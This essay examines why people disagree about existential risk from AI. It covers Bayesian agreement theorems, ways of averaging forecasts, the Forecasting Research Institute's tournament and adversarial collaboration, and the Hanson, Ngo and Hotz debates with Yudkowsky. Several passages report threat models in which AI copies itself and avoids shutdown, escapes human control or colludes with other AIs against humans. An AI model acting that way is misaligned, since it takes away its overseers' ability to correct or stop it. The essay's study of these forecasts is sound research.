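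Paul could accept all this and still point to incidents in which a safeguard worked as its designers had intended. A Chatham House study that Borrie cites describes many cases in which a person prevented nuclear use by distrusting the system's information, and these would be harder for Paul to explain. High reliability theory also has critics who don't rely on Sagan's cases. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that the theory's findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

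Some people find a near miss reassuring without reasoning as Paul does. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied people who had come through earlier hazards, such as hurricanes, unharmed by chance. When people saw these near misses as disasters that didn't occur, they underestimated the danger of the next hazard and made riskier decisions. NASA officials similarly treated a partly eroded booster seal as proof of a safety margin.

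### What someone else's estimate can tell us

People who can't agree about the evidence might still learn from each other's conclusions. In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people can't "agree to disagree" if they start with the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's present credences. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Under these conditions, their credences must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other.

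For example, suppose Anna and Ben both start by putting the probability of danger at 1 percent, and each privately runs a separate test. A positive result multiplies the odds of danger by 10, and a negative one divides them by 10. Anna's test is positive, so she rises to 9 percent. Ben's is negative, so he falls to 0.1 percent. When they tell each other their new estimates, each can work out the other's result. The two results cancel, and both people return to 1 percent.

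Later researchers extended the theorem to many other settings. *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (2012) says this work gives the impression that only a "pathological model" would let interacting Bayesians agree to disagree. Yet people who disagree about AI have discussed it for months and barely changed their views.

The shared prior is the condition that most clearly fails in such disputes. Anna could learn from Ben's 0.1 percent because she knew he had started where she did, so his low figure had to come from a test. If he had started at 0.1 percent and run no test, she would have learned nothing about the danger from his number. The results from Acemoglu and colleagues cast doubt on economists' common justification for assuming a shared prior, which is that long experience of the same world will produce one.

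The other conditions are also unrealistic. People know that others don't update perfectly, so the sceptic may attribute her friend's 20 percent to bad reasoning rather than good evidence. He may suspect that she has a professional interest in a low number. Their stated numbers may also differ from their credences, since the way someone asks the question can change the answer by several orders of magnitude. Governments keep much of the evidence about nuclear accidents secret, so outsiders can't tell whether an official's confidence comes from better information.

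### Disagreement between equals

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that when people disagree with someone they consider just as well informed and just as good at judging the evidence, they should give both opinions equal weight. Another philosopher, David Christensen, supports a similar view with the example of two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually right, but this time one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither has good reason to assume that the other made the mistake.

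Elga argues that someone who always favoured her own side would end up with an absurd self-confidence. After many disagreements with an equal, she would conclude that she had been right more often and must be the better judge, although nobody had ever checked the answers.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose that evidence supports 0.1 percent, and the sceptic judged it correctly while her friend made a mistake. On the equal weight view, both should move to the same estimate, even though only the sceptic reasoned well. Kelly accepts that the friend's opinion is some evidence, but he thinks it should be added to the original evidence rather than replace it.

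Christensen answers that the sceptic can't show that her friend's reasoning is wrong by assuming her own is correct, because her reasoning is what they disagree about. This is convincing for the restaurant bill, where both friends know how reliable they usually are. For a catastrophe that has never happened, no comparable record can show that two people are equally reliable. Elga himself thinks that people who disagree about a large, messy subject usually disagree about many connected questions too, and so may not regard each other as equals. The sceptic and her friend could therefore both accept Elga's view and keep their estimates.

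### Two ways to average

Someone who does want to give 0.1 percent and 20 percent equal weight must still decide how to average them. The ordinary arithmetic mean is about 10 percent. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of their product:

√(1/999 × 1/4) ≈ 1/63

Odds of 1 to 63 are a probability of about 1.6 percent, less than a sixth of the arithmetic mean.

The arithmetic mean suits an onlooker who thinks each person is equally likely to have the right probability, just as it suits someone weighing two background models. It also gives consistent totals when people divide a risk into parts. Suppose the sceptic's 0.1 percent consists of 0.05 percent for nuclear war and 0.05 percent for AI, and her friend's 20 percent consists of 1 percent and 19 percent. Averaging each part arithmetically and adding the results gives 10 percent, the same as averaging the totals. The geometric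 mean of odds gives 1.3 percent when applied to the parts and 1.6 percent when applied to the totals.

The main argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether people average their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both people learn something with a likelihood ratio of 10. The geometric mean is 14 percent in either order, but the arithmetic mean is 53 percent if they average first and 36 percent if they update first. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the onlooker should also update the weight given to each person's view. The friend thought the new evidence more likely than the sceptic did, so the friend's view should get more weight once the evidence arrives. With the weights corrected, the arithmetic mean is 53 percent in either order.

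The two averages also respond differently to very low estimates. If the sceptic's figure were 1 in 15 million instead of 0.1 percent, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 10 percent, so it barely reflects how low her estimate is. The geometric mean would fall to about 1 in 7,700. That sensitivity is an advantage if she has good reasons for such a low number, but a serious drawback if she chose it only to mean "very unlikely".

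Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 percent, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. Even if he is right, expected deaths still depend on the average of the possible risks, including the unlikely high ones.

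Neither average is reliable when two people have independent evidence. In Anna and Ben's case, the geometric mean happens to give the right answer of 1 percent, while the arithmetic mean gives 4.6 percent. But if both tests had been positive, Anna and Ben would each have estimated 9 percent before they spoke, and both averages would also have been 9 percent. Combining the two results correctly gives 50 percent.

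## What happened when disagreeing forecasters were brought together

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about human extinction would agree more if it paid them to persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October. The 169 participants, a mix of specialists and superforecasters, answered 172 questions about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, AI and related subjects. They forecast first alone, then in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

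Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the specialists and superforecasters did not settle on good estimates together. They were supposed to, because the specialists had the knowledge and the superforecasters had a record of accuracy. The table shows each group's median estimates for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the specialist estimates for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in that risk.

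| | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the groups' estimates differed most on AI and least on nuclear war when measured in percentage points. But as a ratio, their gap on extinction through nuclear war is almost as large as the one on extinction through AI. People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others, so the disagreement was not only about AI.

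Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) calls this the tournament's most puzzling scientific result, because the participants had exchanged millions of words and had money at stake.

### Scoring people on how well they predict each other

The institute called skill at predicting other participants' forecasts "intersubjective accuracy". The participants who were best at it gave lower estimates of every risk. People who understand others' views might be better judges of risk, but the scoring method could also explain the pattern. Suppose the median forecast is 1 percent, and everyone's prediction of it falls about halfway between that figure and their own estimate. A worried participant who believes 30 percent predicts 15 percent and misses by 14 percentage points. A sceptic who believes 0.01 percent predicts about 0.5 percent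 and misses by half a point. If the score counts errors in percentage points, the sceptic does much better, whatever the real risk is.

Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Their long-range forecasts were also unusually extreme, but their short-range forecasts were not. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when any embarrassing result was decades away. This explanation fits the data, but someone who sincerely believed that AI will become dangerous only after several more years of progress would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

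### Complaints about the tournament

Several participants blamed the format. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, one doubted that comment threads were good enough for such a complex subject and said they had wanted to set up calls. Another had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Alexander thought that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussing them alongside many other questions was too little time to absorb them.

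Others doubted that the specialists were typical of their fields. About 42 percent of the specialists had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that gives unusual weight to extinction risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The specialists also dropped out at a higher rate, 51 percent compared with 19 percent. One commenter argued that specialists willing to spend months debating extinction risk with strangers are probably more open than most to unorthodox ideas. According to the tournament's report, its specialists might not be representative, so the 3 percent figure for AI can't be taken as the view of AI experts in general.

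The institute had also asked for percentages, and its survey of the public suggests that this may have inflated the answers. A critic pointed out that even if the effect were smaller for participants than for the public, it could still have inflated superforecasters' estimates 1,000-fold and specialists' 10,000-fold. If so, asking for odds would have produced median estimates for extinction caused by AI of about 1 in 260,000 from the superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 from the specialists, and the disagreement would have disappeared. Those factors are guesses, but they show that the wording could affect the gap between the groups as well as the size of their estimates.

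### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The institute's next project dealt with the complaints about format. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, and it ran in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

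This time there were only 22 participants and one subject. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction caused by AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended or approved them. The two groups argued on a forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

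The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined such a catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. Unlike Carlsmith's definition, this one excludes a future in which billions of people survive but permanently lose power to AI.

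| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to about 170, but the debate probably caused little of that drop. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released just before the project began. One had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. The sixth cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which is the only reason that sounds like an argument from the debate.

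Part of the gap arose because sceptics thought it much harder to kill everyone than to kill most people. But when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the medians were still far apart, at 1 percent for the sceptics and 32 percent for the other group.

Scholars in other adversarial collaborations report more change in beliefs. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together and could point to the results, whereas the forecasters could not run an experiment on human extinction. The sceptics chosen were also less likely to change their minds, because they had already spent four months in the tournament without being persuaded. People new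 to the arguments might have changed their minds more.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, the first being that the groups had misunderstood each other. At the end of the project, they asked every participant for the best arguments on both sides. The concerned participants gave nearly the same sceptical arguments as the sceptics did: that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics described the concerned participants' arguments almost as accurately.

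A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out one of its arguments, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Soares and Carlsmith argued about a related choice, whether to list the requirements for catastrophe or for survival. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who made the point, so the omission may not matter much.

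Being able to repeat an argument is also a modest test of understanding it. Three of the concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people on both sides still felt misunderstood. Still, the results are evidence against Alexander's suggestion that the sceptics simply hadn't heard the case properly.

### How much a crux is worth

The second possible explanation was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. If so, there should be cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the groups together by 2030. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of them. For each question, they estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes.

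Suppose Alice puts existential catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will be seen to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and that would raise her estimate to 28 percent. Her estimate if it doesn't happen follows from the rule that her credence today must equal the average of her possible later ones:

35% × 28% + 65% × x = 20%

This makes x about 15.7 percent.

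Rosenberg and colleagues measure the value of a crux by how much the answer would improve a person's expected logarithmic score. Alice's expected score is now 0.500, calculated with natural logarithms, and lower scores are better. After a yes it would be 0.593, because 28 percent is closer to even odds and leaves her less certain. After a no it would be 0.435. Weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, these average 0.490, so the crux is worth 0.010 to her. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would reduce her expected score to zero, so it would be worth 0.500. The crux therefore gives her about 2 percent of the improvement she would get from the oracle.

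The best questions were about as good as that for the median concerned participant. Six questions were worth nothing to the median person in either group, including whether the American economy would grow by at least 4 percent a year until 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before using them.

When the researchers took each person's own best question, the median value rose to 5 percent of the oracle for the concerned group and nearly 10 percent for the sceptics. These figures are probably too high, because the largest of more than thirty hurried estimates tends to be large partly by mistake.

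### Cruxes that bring people together or push them apart

A question can be informative to two people without reducing their disagreement. The ideal crux is a question on which they agree about what each answer would imply but disagree about how likely each answer is. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and another at 40 percent. Both would raise their estimate to 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would put it below 1 percent if it didn't. The first thinks such growth has a 1 percent chance, and the second thinks it has a 44 percent chance. Once they learned whether the growth had happened, they would almost agree about the risk of extinction.

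Nobody in the project found a question like that. The best one was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced systems could do three things: work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. It was the most effective crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while the next best question was the most effective for seven.

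| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 1% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe if there is one | 1% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe if there isn't | 0.10% | 22.8% |

The groups disagreed about how likely the finding was, as they should for a good crux. But they also disagreed about what it would mean, since their median estimates would still differ by a factor of 25 even if testers found all three abilities.

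The researchers illustrate the effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake puts existential catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael puts it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If testers report the three abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5 percent, Blake barely moves, and the gap grows to 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael goes down to 19.4 percent and the gap shrinks to 19.2. Blake gives the finding a 15 percent chance and Yael 31.5 percent, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 22.2 percent. The expected gap is then

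22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is about one percentage point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues compare estimates on a logarithmic scale instead of in percentage points, and on that scale the crux closes 5.35 percent of the gap. Most of the expected agreement comes from the case in which testers find nothing and people like Yael become a little less worried.

Some concerned participants would find a yes reassuring, because it would show that testers could catch dangerous abilities in time. One sceptic thought that a system might meet the conditions "only barely" and still be harmless. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project pointed out that one condition is much harder to meet than the rest for the largest models, which need specialised hardware. People could therefore disagree about whether a test result counts as a yes and about what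 it means.

Answers to other questions would move the groups' estimates further apart. One question asked whether, by 2030, at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median estimate among the concerned participants would fall to 6 percent, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs. A "no" was more likely, and it would make the concerned participants more worried without changing most sceptics' estimates.

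Events before 2030 could increase agreement by more than 5 percent. The researchers asked about each crux separately, so nobody knows how people would react if several surprising things happened together. The Forecasting Research Institute also says that better cruxes may exist and invites readers to propose them. But even with better cruxes, a sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1 percent can't expect that estimate to change much. All these figures describe how people think they would react, which may differ from how they will.

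### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed more about the longer term. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically important mental work, with medians of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

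Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Median chance of a bad outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The medians for the sceptics' three periods add up to about 40 percent rather than 30 because each median can come from a different person. On these figures the sceptics are not confident that AI will turn out well, but they expect trouble later and in milder forms than the concerned group does. Some said that advanced AI might still need people for a "long tail" of difficult tasks, as self-driving cars have. Others thought that machines would take much longer to match human physical abilities, or that people might decide not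 to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave that last possibility about a 20 percent chance, compared with 4 percent for the concerned group.

Much of the agreement comes from asking about a broader event over a longer time. The groups remained as far apart as before on extinction by 2100. Their median probabilities that AI would intentionally cause it were 0.02 percent and 12 percent, a factor of 600 apart. For people deliberately using AI to cause it, the medians were 0.03 percent and 0.5 percent, a factor of 17 apart. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether AI systems will themselves act against people this century. Several sceptics still thought their own numbers alarming, and one said that a 1 percent risk was high.

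### Different outlooks

The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans came. These are two of the reference classes described earlier that gave such different starting estimates. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous first.

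One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary said this counts as a general outlook only if the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. Otherwise, they may be making an exception for an idea they like. Another reader replied that the concerned group has to make long arguments because they must explain why the future will differ from the past, while a sceptic can simply point out that nothing like this has ever happened.

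The first reader accepted that explanation but didn't think it helped the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them. This reader also thought that if an argument fails to persuade a group selected for good judgement, that is strong evidence against it. It is some evidence, but its strength depends on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to questions like this one.

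For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. If the median superforecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI rose to at least 5 percent, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people treat a change of mind by someone whose reasoning they trust as a sign of new evidence. This is sensible for each person, but it makes it hard for new information to spread between the groups.

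### What the first results showed

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's forecasts on the 38 questions answered by then. Superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

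Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
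| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results are far from independent, because faster progress in language models would improve all of them. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The right figure is probably much closer to what one result gives by itself, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

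The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They had expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists had also been more optimistic about the price of clean hydrogen. Expecting faster change had helped them on AI, but it made their climate forecasts less accurate.

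The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of risk for 2100. Skill may still matter, because the 38 questions measured it only roughly, and a rough measure can hide a weak correlation. The most and least worried participants had also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range questions about AI, so the answers to those questions can't show which group is right.

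A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that some forecasters with excellent results elsewhere, including the group Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster does. The commenter admitted that this sample was tiny and might be biased.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have said that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and specialists at 9 percent. A yes would favour the specialists' forecast by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1. Neither answer would be much evidence about the risk of extinction, because the sceptics and the concerned participants in the later project already agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive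 this century.

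## Why forum and public debates about existential risk stall

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics and concerned participants, who had agreed definitions, shared questions and regular calls but barely changed their estimates. Most arguments about existential risk take place on blogs, forums and stages, without that help. Two of the longest were Eliezer Yudkowsky's debates with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 and the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021. Both were in writing, so readers can see where they stalled.

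*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts the two wrote for their shared blog. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go from insignificant to controlling the world within weeks, which he called "foom". Hanson decided that the real dispute was about whether one project could leave everyone else behind. That would require a series of powerful insights into how to design a mind, and he thought most progress came from slowly accumulating knowledge. Yudkowsky thought the trouble lay in Hanson's economic models, which treated AIs as cheaper than people but otherwise much like them. The models ignored AIs' internal design, so they couldn't show what happens when someone changes it. After about a month, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "feeling burned" and doubted they would finish. Two days later, Hanson wrote that "there's just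 not much there" at the core of Yudkowsky's argument.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again on stage in 2011, and in 2013 Hanson was still correcting Yudkowsky's account of Hanson's position. A commenter on a later post on the forum LessWrong, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, put Hanson's probability of doom from AI below 1 percent and Yudkowsky's above 99 percent. If those figures are right, their odds differ by a factor of almost 10,000.

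Ngo and Yudkowsky talked on a chat server in September 2021, with Nate Soares as moderator. Yudkowsky argued that any AI capable enough to save the world would rely on the same general problem-solving ability that makes AI dangerous. Ngo thought AIs might be able to help with research, including AI safety research, for a long time before they became dangerous. After the second conversation, he said he understood the outline of Yudkowsky's views but hadn't changed his mind much. He then wrote *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* to set out his own case, because he had spent most of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's. Other researchers joined later discussions, and the series ended with MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) and an invitation to readers to send questions.

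### One word for different things

Hanson and Yudkowsky at first used "unfriendly" in different senses. Hanson used it for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky used it to describe an AI's values and behaviour, so in his sense a single all-powerful AI could be friendly if it treated people well. After Hanson reworded his sentence, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on Hanson's list and suggested more.

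The word "gradual" causes similar confusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Hanson expected the AI revolution to be "a gradual affair", like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolutions. But Hanson had guessed that the world economy might come to double every week to month. Even doubling monthly, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Few readers would call that gradual, so someone who knew only the label would misjudge how much the two men disagreed.

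In 2021, the word "miracle" caused confusion between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky had said that humanity should keep its mind open for a miracle. Ngo took that to mean an event of negligible probability, and was surprised to learn that Yudkowsky wanted people to prepare for one. When Ngo asked how likely it was that a miracle would save humanity, Yudkowsky would say only that it was less than 10 percent, which could mean 9 percent or one in a million. Ngo then said he was much less sure how far they disagreed, at least about how AIs think.

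### Who has to prove their case

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools would improve one another until the company could take over the world. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He later argued that Yudkowsky's forecast went far beyond what nearly all AI researchers and growth economists would accept, and that it relied on "unvetted abstractions", meaning concepts that no research community had tested on real problems. He therefore thought Yudkowsky had to supply the evidence.

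Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's own paper on growth with machine intelligence also applied a new model to a world nobody had observed, and that most economists would reject its conclusions too. He found Hanson's objection hard to answer because his own argument was about minds unlike any that economists had studied, and he could say little about them if Hanson ruled out all untested ideas.

Yudkowsky and Hanson tried to find a referee. Yudkowsky suggested James Miller, who had written a guest post for the debate, but Hanson wasn't sure that Miller had worked much on economic growth. Hanson suggested his colleague Garett Jones, who turned out to have read and liked Hanson's paper. Choosing a referee raised the original dispute again, because a growth economist is the right judge only if AI will behave like the economies that growth economists study.

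Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to set an existential risk aside, and he thinks they need an exceptionally strong case. He criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Emergency doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and he thinks people should treat existential risks the same way. As a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights.

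Price is asking what people should do about the risk, which is a different question from Hanson's about what they should believe. Someone who accepts Hanson's demand for evidence might end up with an estimate of 1 in 1,000, which is still 10,000 times Price's limit. They could reasonably think the catastrophe is very unlikely but still deserves precautions. But Price's comparison takes little account of the downsides of those precautions, which could be large if they meant giving up much of the benefit of AI.

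### Answering one point at a time

A person's estimate often depends on many arguments, but a reply usually addresses only one. Suppose a woman starts with odds of 1 to 100 on a catastrophe and then accepts five independent arguments for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Together they multiply her odds by 243, which raises her probability to 71 percent. If a critic persuades her that one of the arguments is worthless, her probability falls to 45 percent. The critic, who started at the same odds and accepted none of the arguments, is still at 1 percent. He may wonder why she hasn't changed her mind after losing the argument, while she may think she has already conceded a lot.

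Hanson tried to move past individual points by summarizing each side's whole view. In his own view, the future inherits a vast stock of small innovations that competition has built up. He described Yudkowsky's as a story in which a team of geniuses creates a god that remakes the universe according to the values they gave it. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't represent his views "even poorly". He then posted a list of his positions without arguments, because he thought they had to be clear about the positions first.

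A 2025 exchange was more polite but stalled at a similar point. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others in which AI soon escapes human control and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. In June, a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* on LessWrong. One of the forecasting models behind the scenario allowed each doubling of AI abilities to take 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, an infinite number of doublings fit into five years, whatever level the AI starts from. Lifland thanked titotal, accepted some of the criticisms and promised corrections. But he still thought such forecasts were useful, because people who plan as if powerful AI were far away are relying on a forecast too. Titotal objected most to people making life decisions based on a weak model, and correcting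 the model couldn't settle that disagreement.

Some arguments also depend on steps that the writer no longer notices. Yudkowsky relied on expected utility, the theory that a rational agent weighs each outcome by its probability and its value. He told Ngo that people might need to do exercises to understand the idea as he did, but that he didn't know how to set them. One exercise might be to work out, a few dozen times, how to trick an agent out of its money when its choices break the theory's rules. He also found that each new listener got stuck somewhere different, so he asked readers not to describe any one of his replies as his main argument.

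Ngo and Yudkowsky's debate about AI safety is hard to summarise. When a reader asked for a short version, someone wrote several paragraphs, which the reader said helped a little. A one-sentence version followed: the two disagreed about how hard it is to make AI safe, so they had talked about things that might explain why. The Alignment Newsletter (2022) later published a summary by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who had revised it after the participants commented on a draft.

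### No event that would settle it

Ngo asked what Yudkowsky's theory had correctly predicted in advance. Yudkowsky answered that it predicts that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen. Ngo thought this was too obvious to count, because a deep theory should also predict things nobody expected. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and everyone already knows how those turned out. He thought that people who refused to draw conclusions from them would rely on some other theory without admitting it.

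He did make one specific prediction, that no one could get an AI to make two strawberries identical down to their cells without the world ending, because any system able to do it would already be dangerous enough to destroy everyone. If he is right, nobody will survive to confirm it. He was less definite about milder events. He would be pleasantly surprised by five years of AI greatly increasing economic output without causing a disaster, but his theory didn't rule it out.

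Ngo and Yudkowsky also drew different conclusions from the same fact. Ngo pointed out that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do some reasoning without seeming to pursue goals. He took this as evidence that AIs could become very capable while remaining fairly safe. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 relied on a huge number of shallow patterns, so it was weak evidence about the more general AIs he feared. He did count it as evidence against Hanson, whom he remembered as expecting AIs to need separate training for each subject. A defender of Hanson could reply that GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge matters more than clever design.

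Even when debaters find an empirical disagreement, they may be unable to test it yet. The programmer George Hotz debated Yudkowsky in August 2023, and wrote in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023) that he was glad they had found one. They disagreed about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligent AIs would find a way to cooperate in a single round, and Hotz thought they wouldn't. Nobody can test this until such AIs exist. Fifteen years earlier, Yudkowsky had told Hanson that AIs able to inspect one another's code could easily band together against humans. Hanson had replied that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and wouldn't want to undermine them by attacking people.

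### From how likely to whether it matters

People arguing about the probability of a catastrophe can easily end up arguing about whether that probability matters. A sceptic says the chance is tiny, and her opponent replies that even a tiny chance is too high with eight billion lives at stake. Hanson noticed this step at the start of the 2008 debate. He accepted that the possible gains were so large that a very small chance of success might tempt someone to invest in UberTool, but asked what would justify believing in even that small chance.

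Critics call the opponent's reply a case of Pascal's mugging. The name comes from Blaise Pascal, who argued that an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God even if God probably doesn't exist. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill a number of people so large that nobody could write out its digits. The threat is almost certainly empty, but anyone who decides by multiplying the harm by its probability has to pay unless she thinks the probability is smaller than one divided by that number. A probability that low is hard to justify, because the stranger can raise the number with a few more words that don't make his story much less believable.

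The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) used smaller numbers in a dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will do this, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Multiplying the probability by the payoff gives an expected gain of 100 happy days. Pascal values that more than his wallet, so he hands the wallet over.

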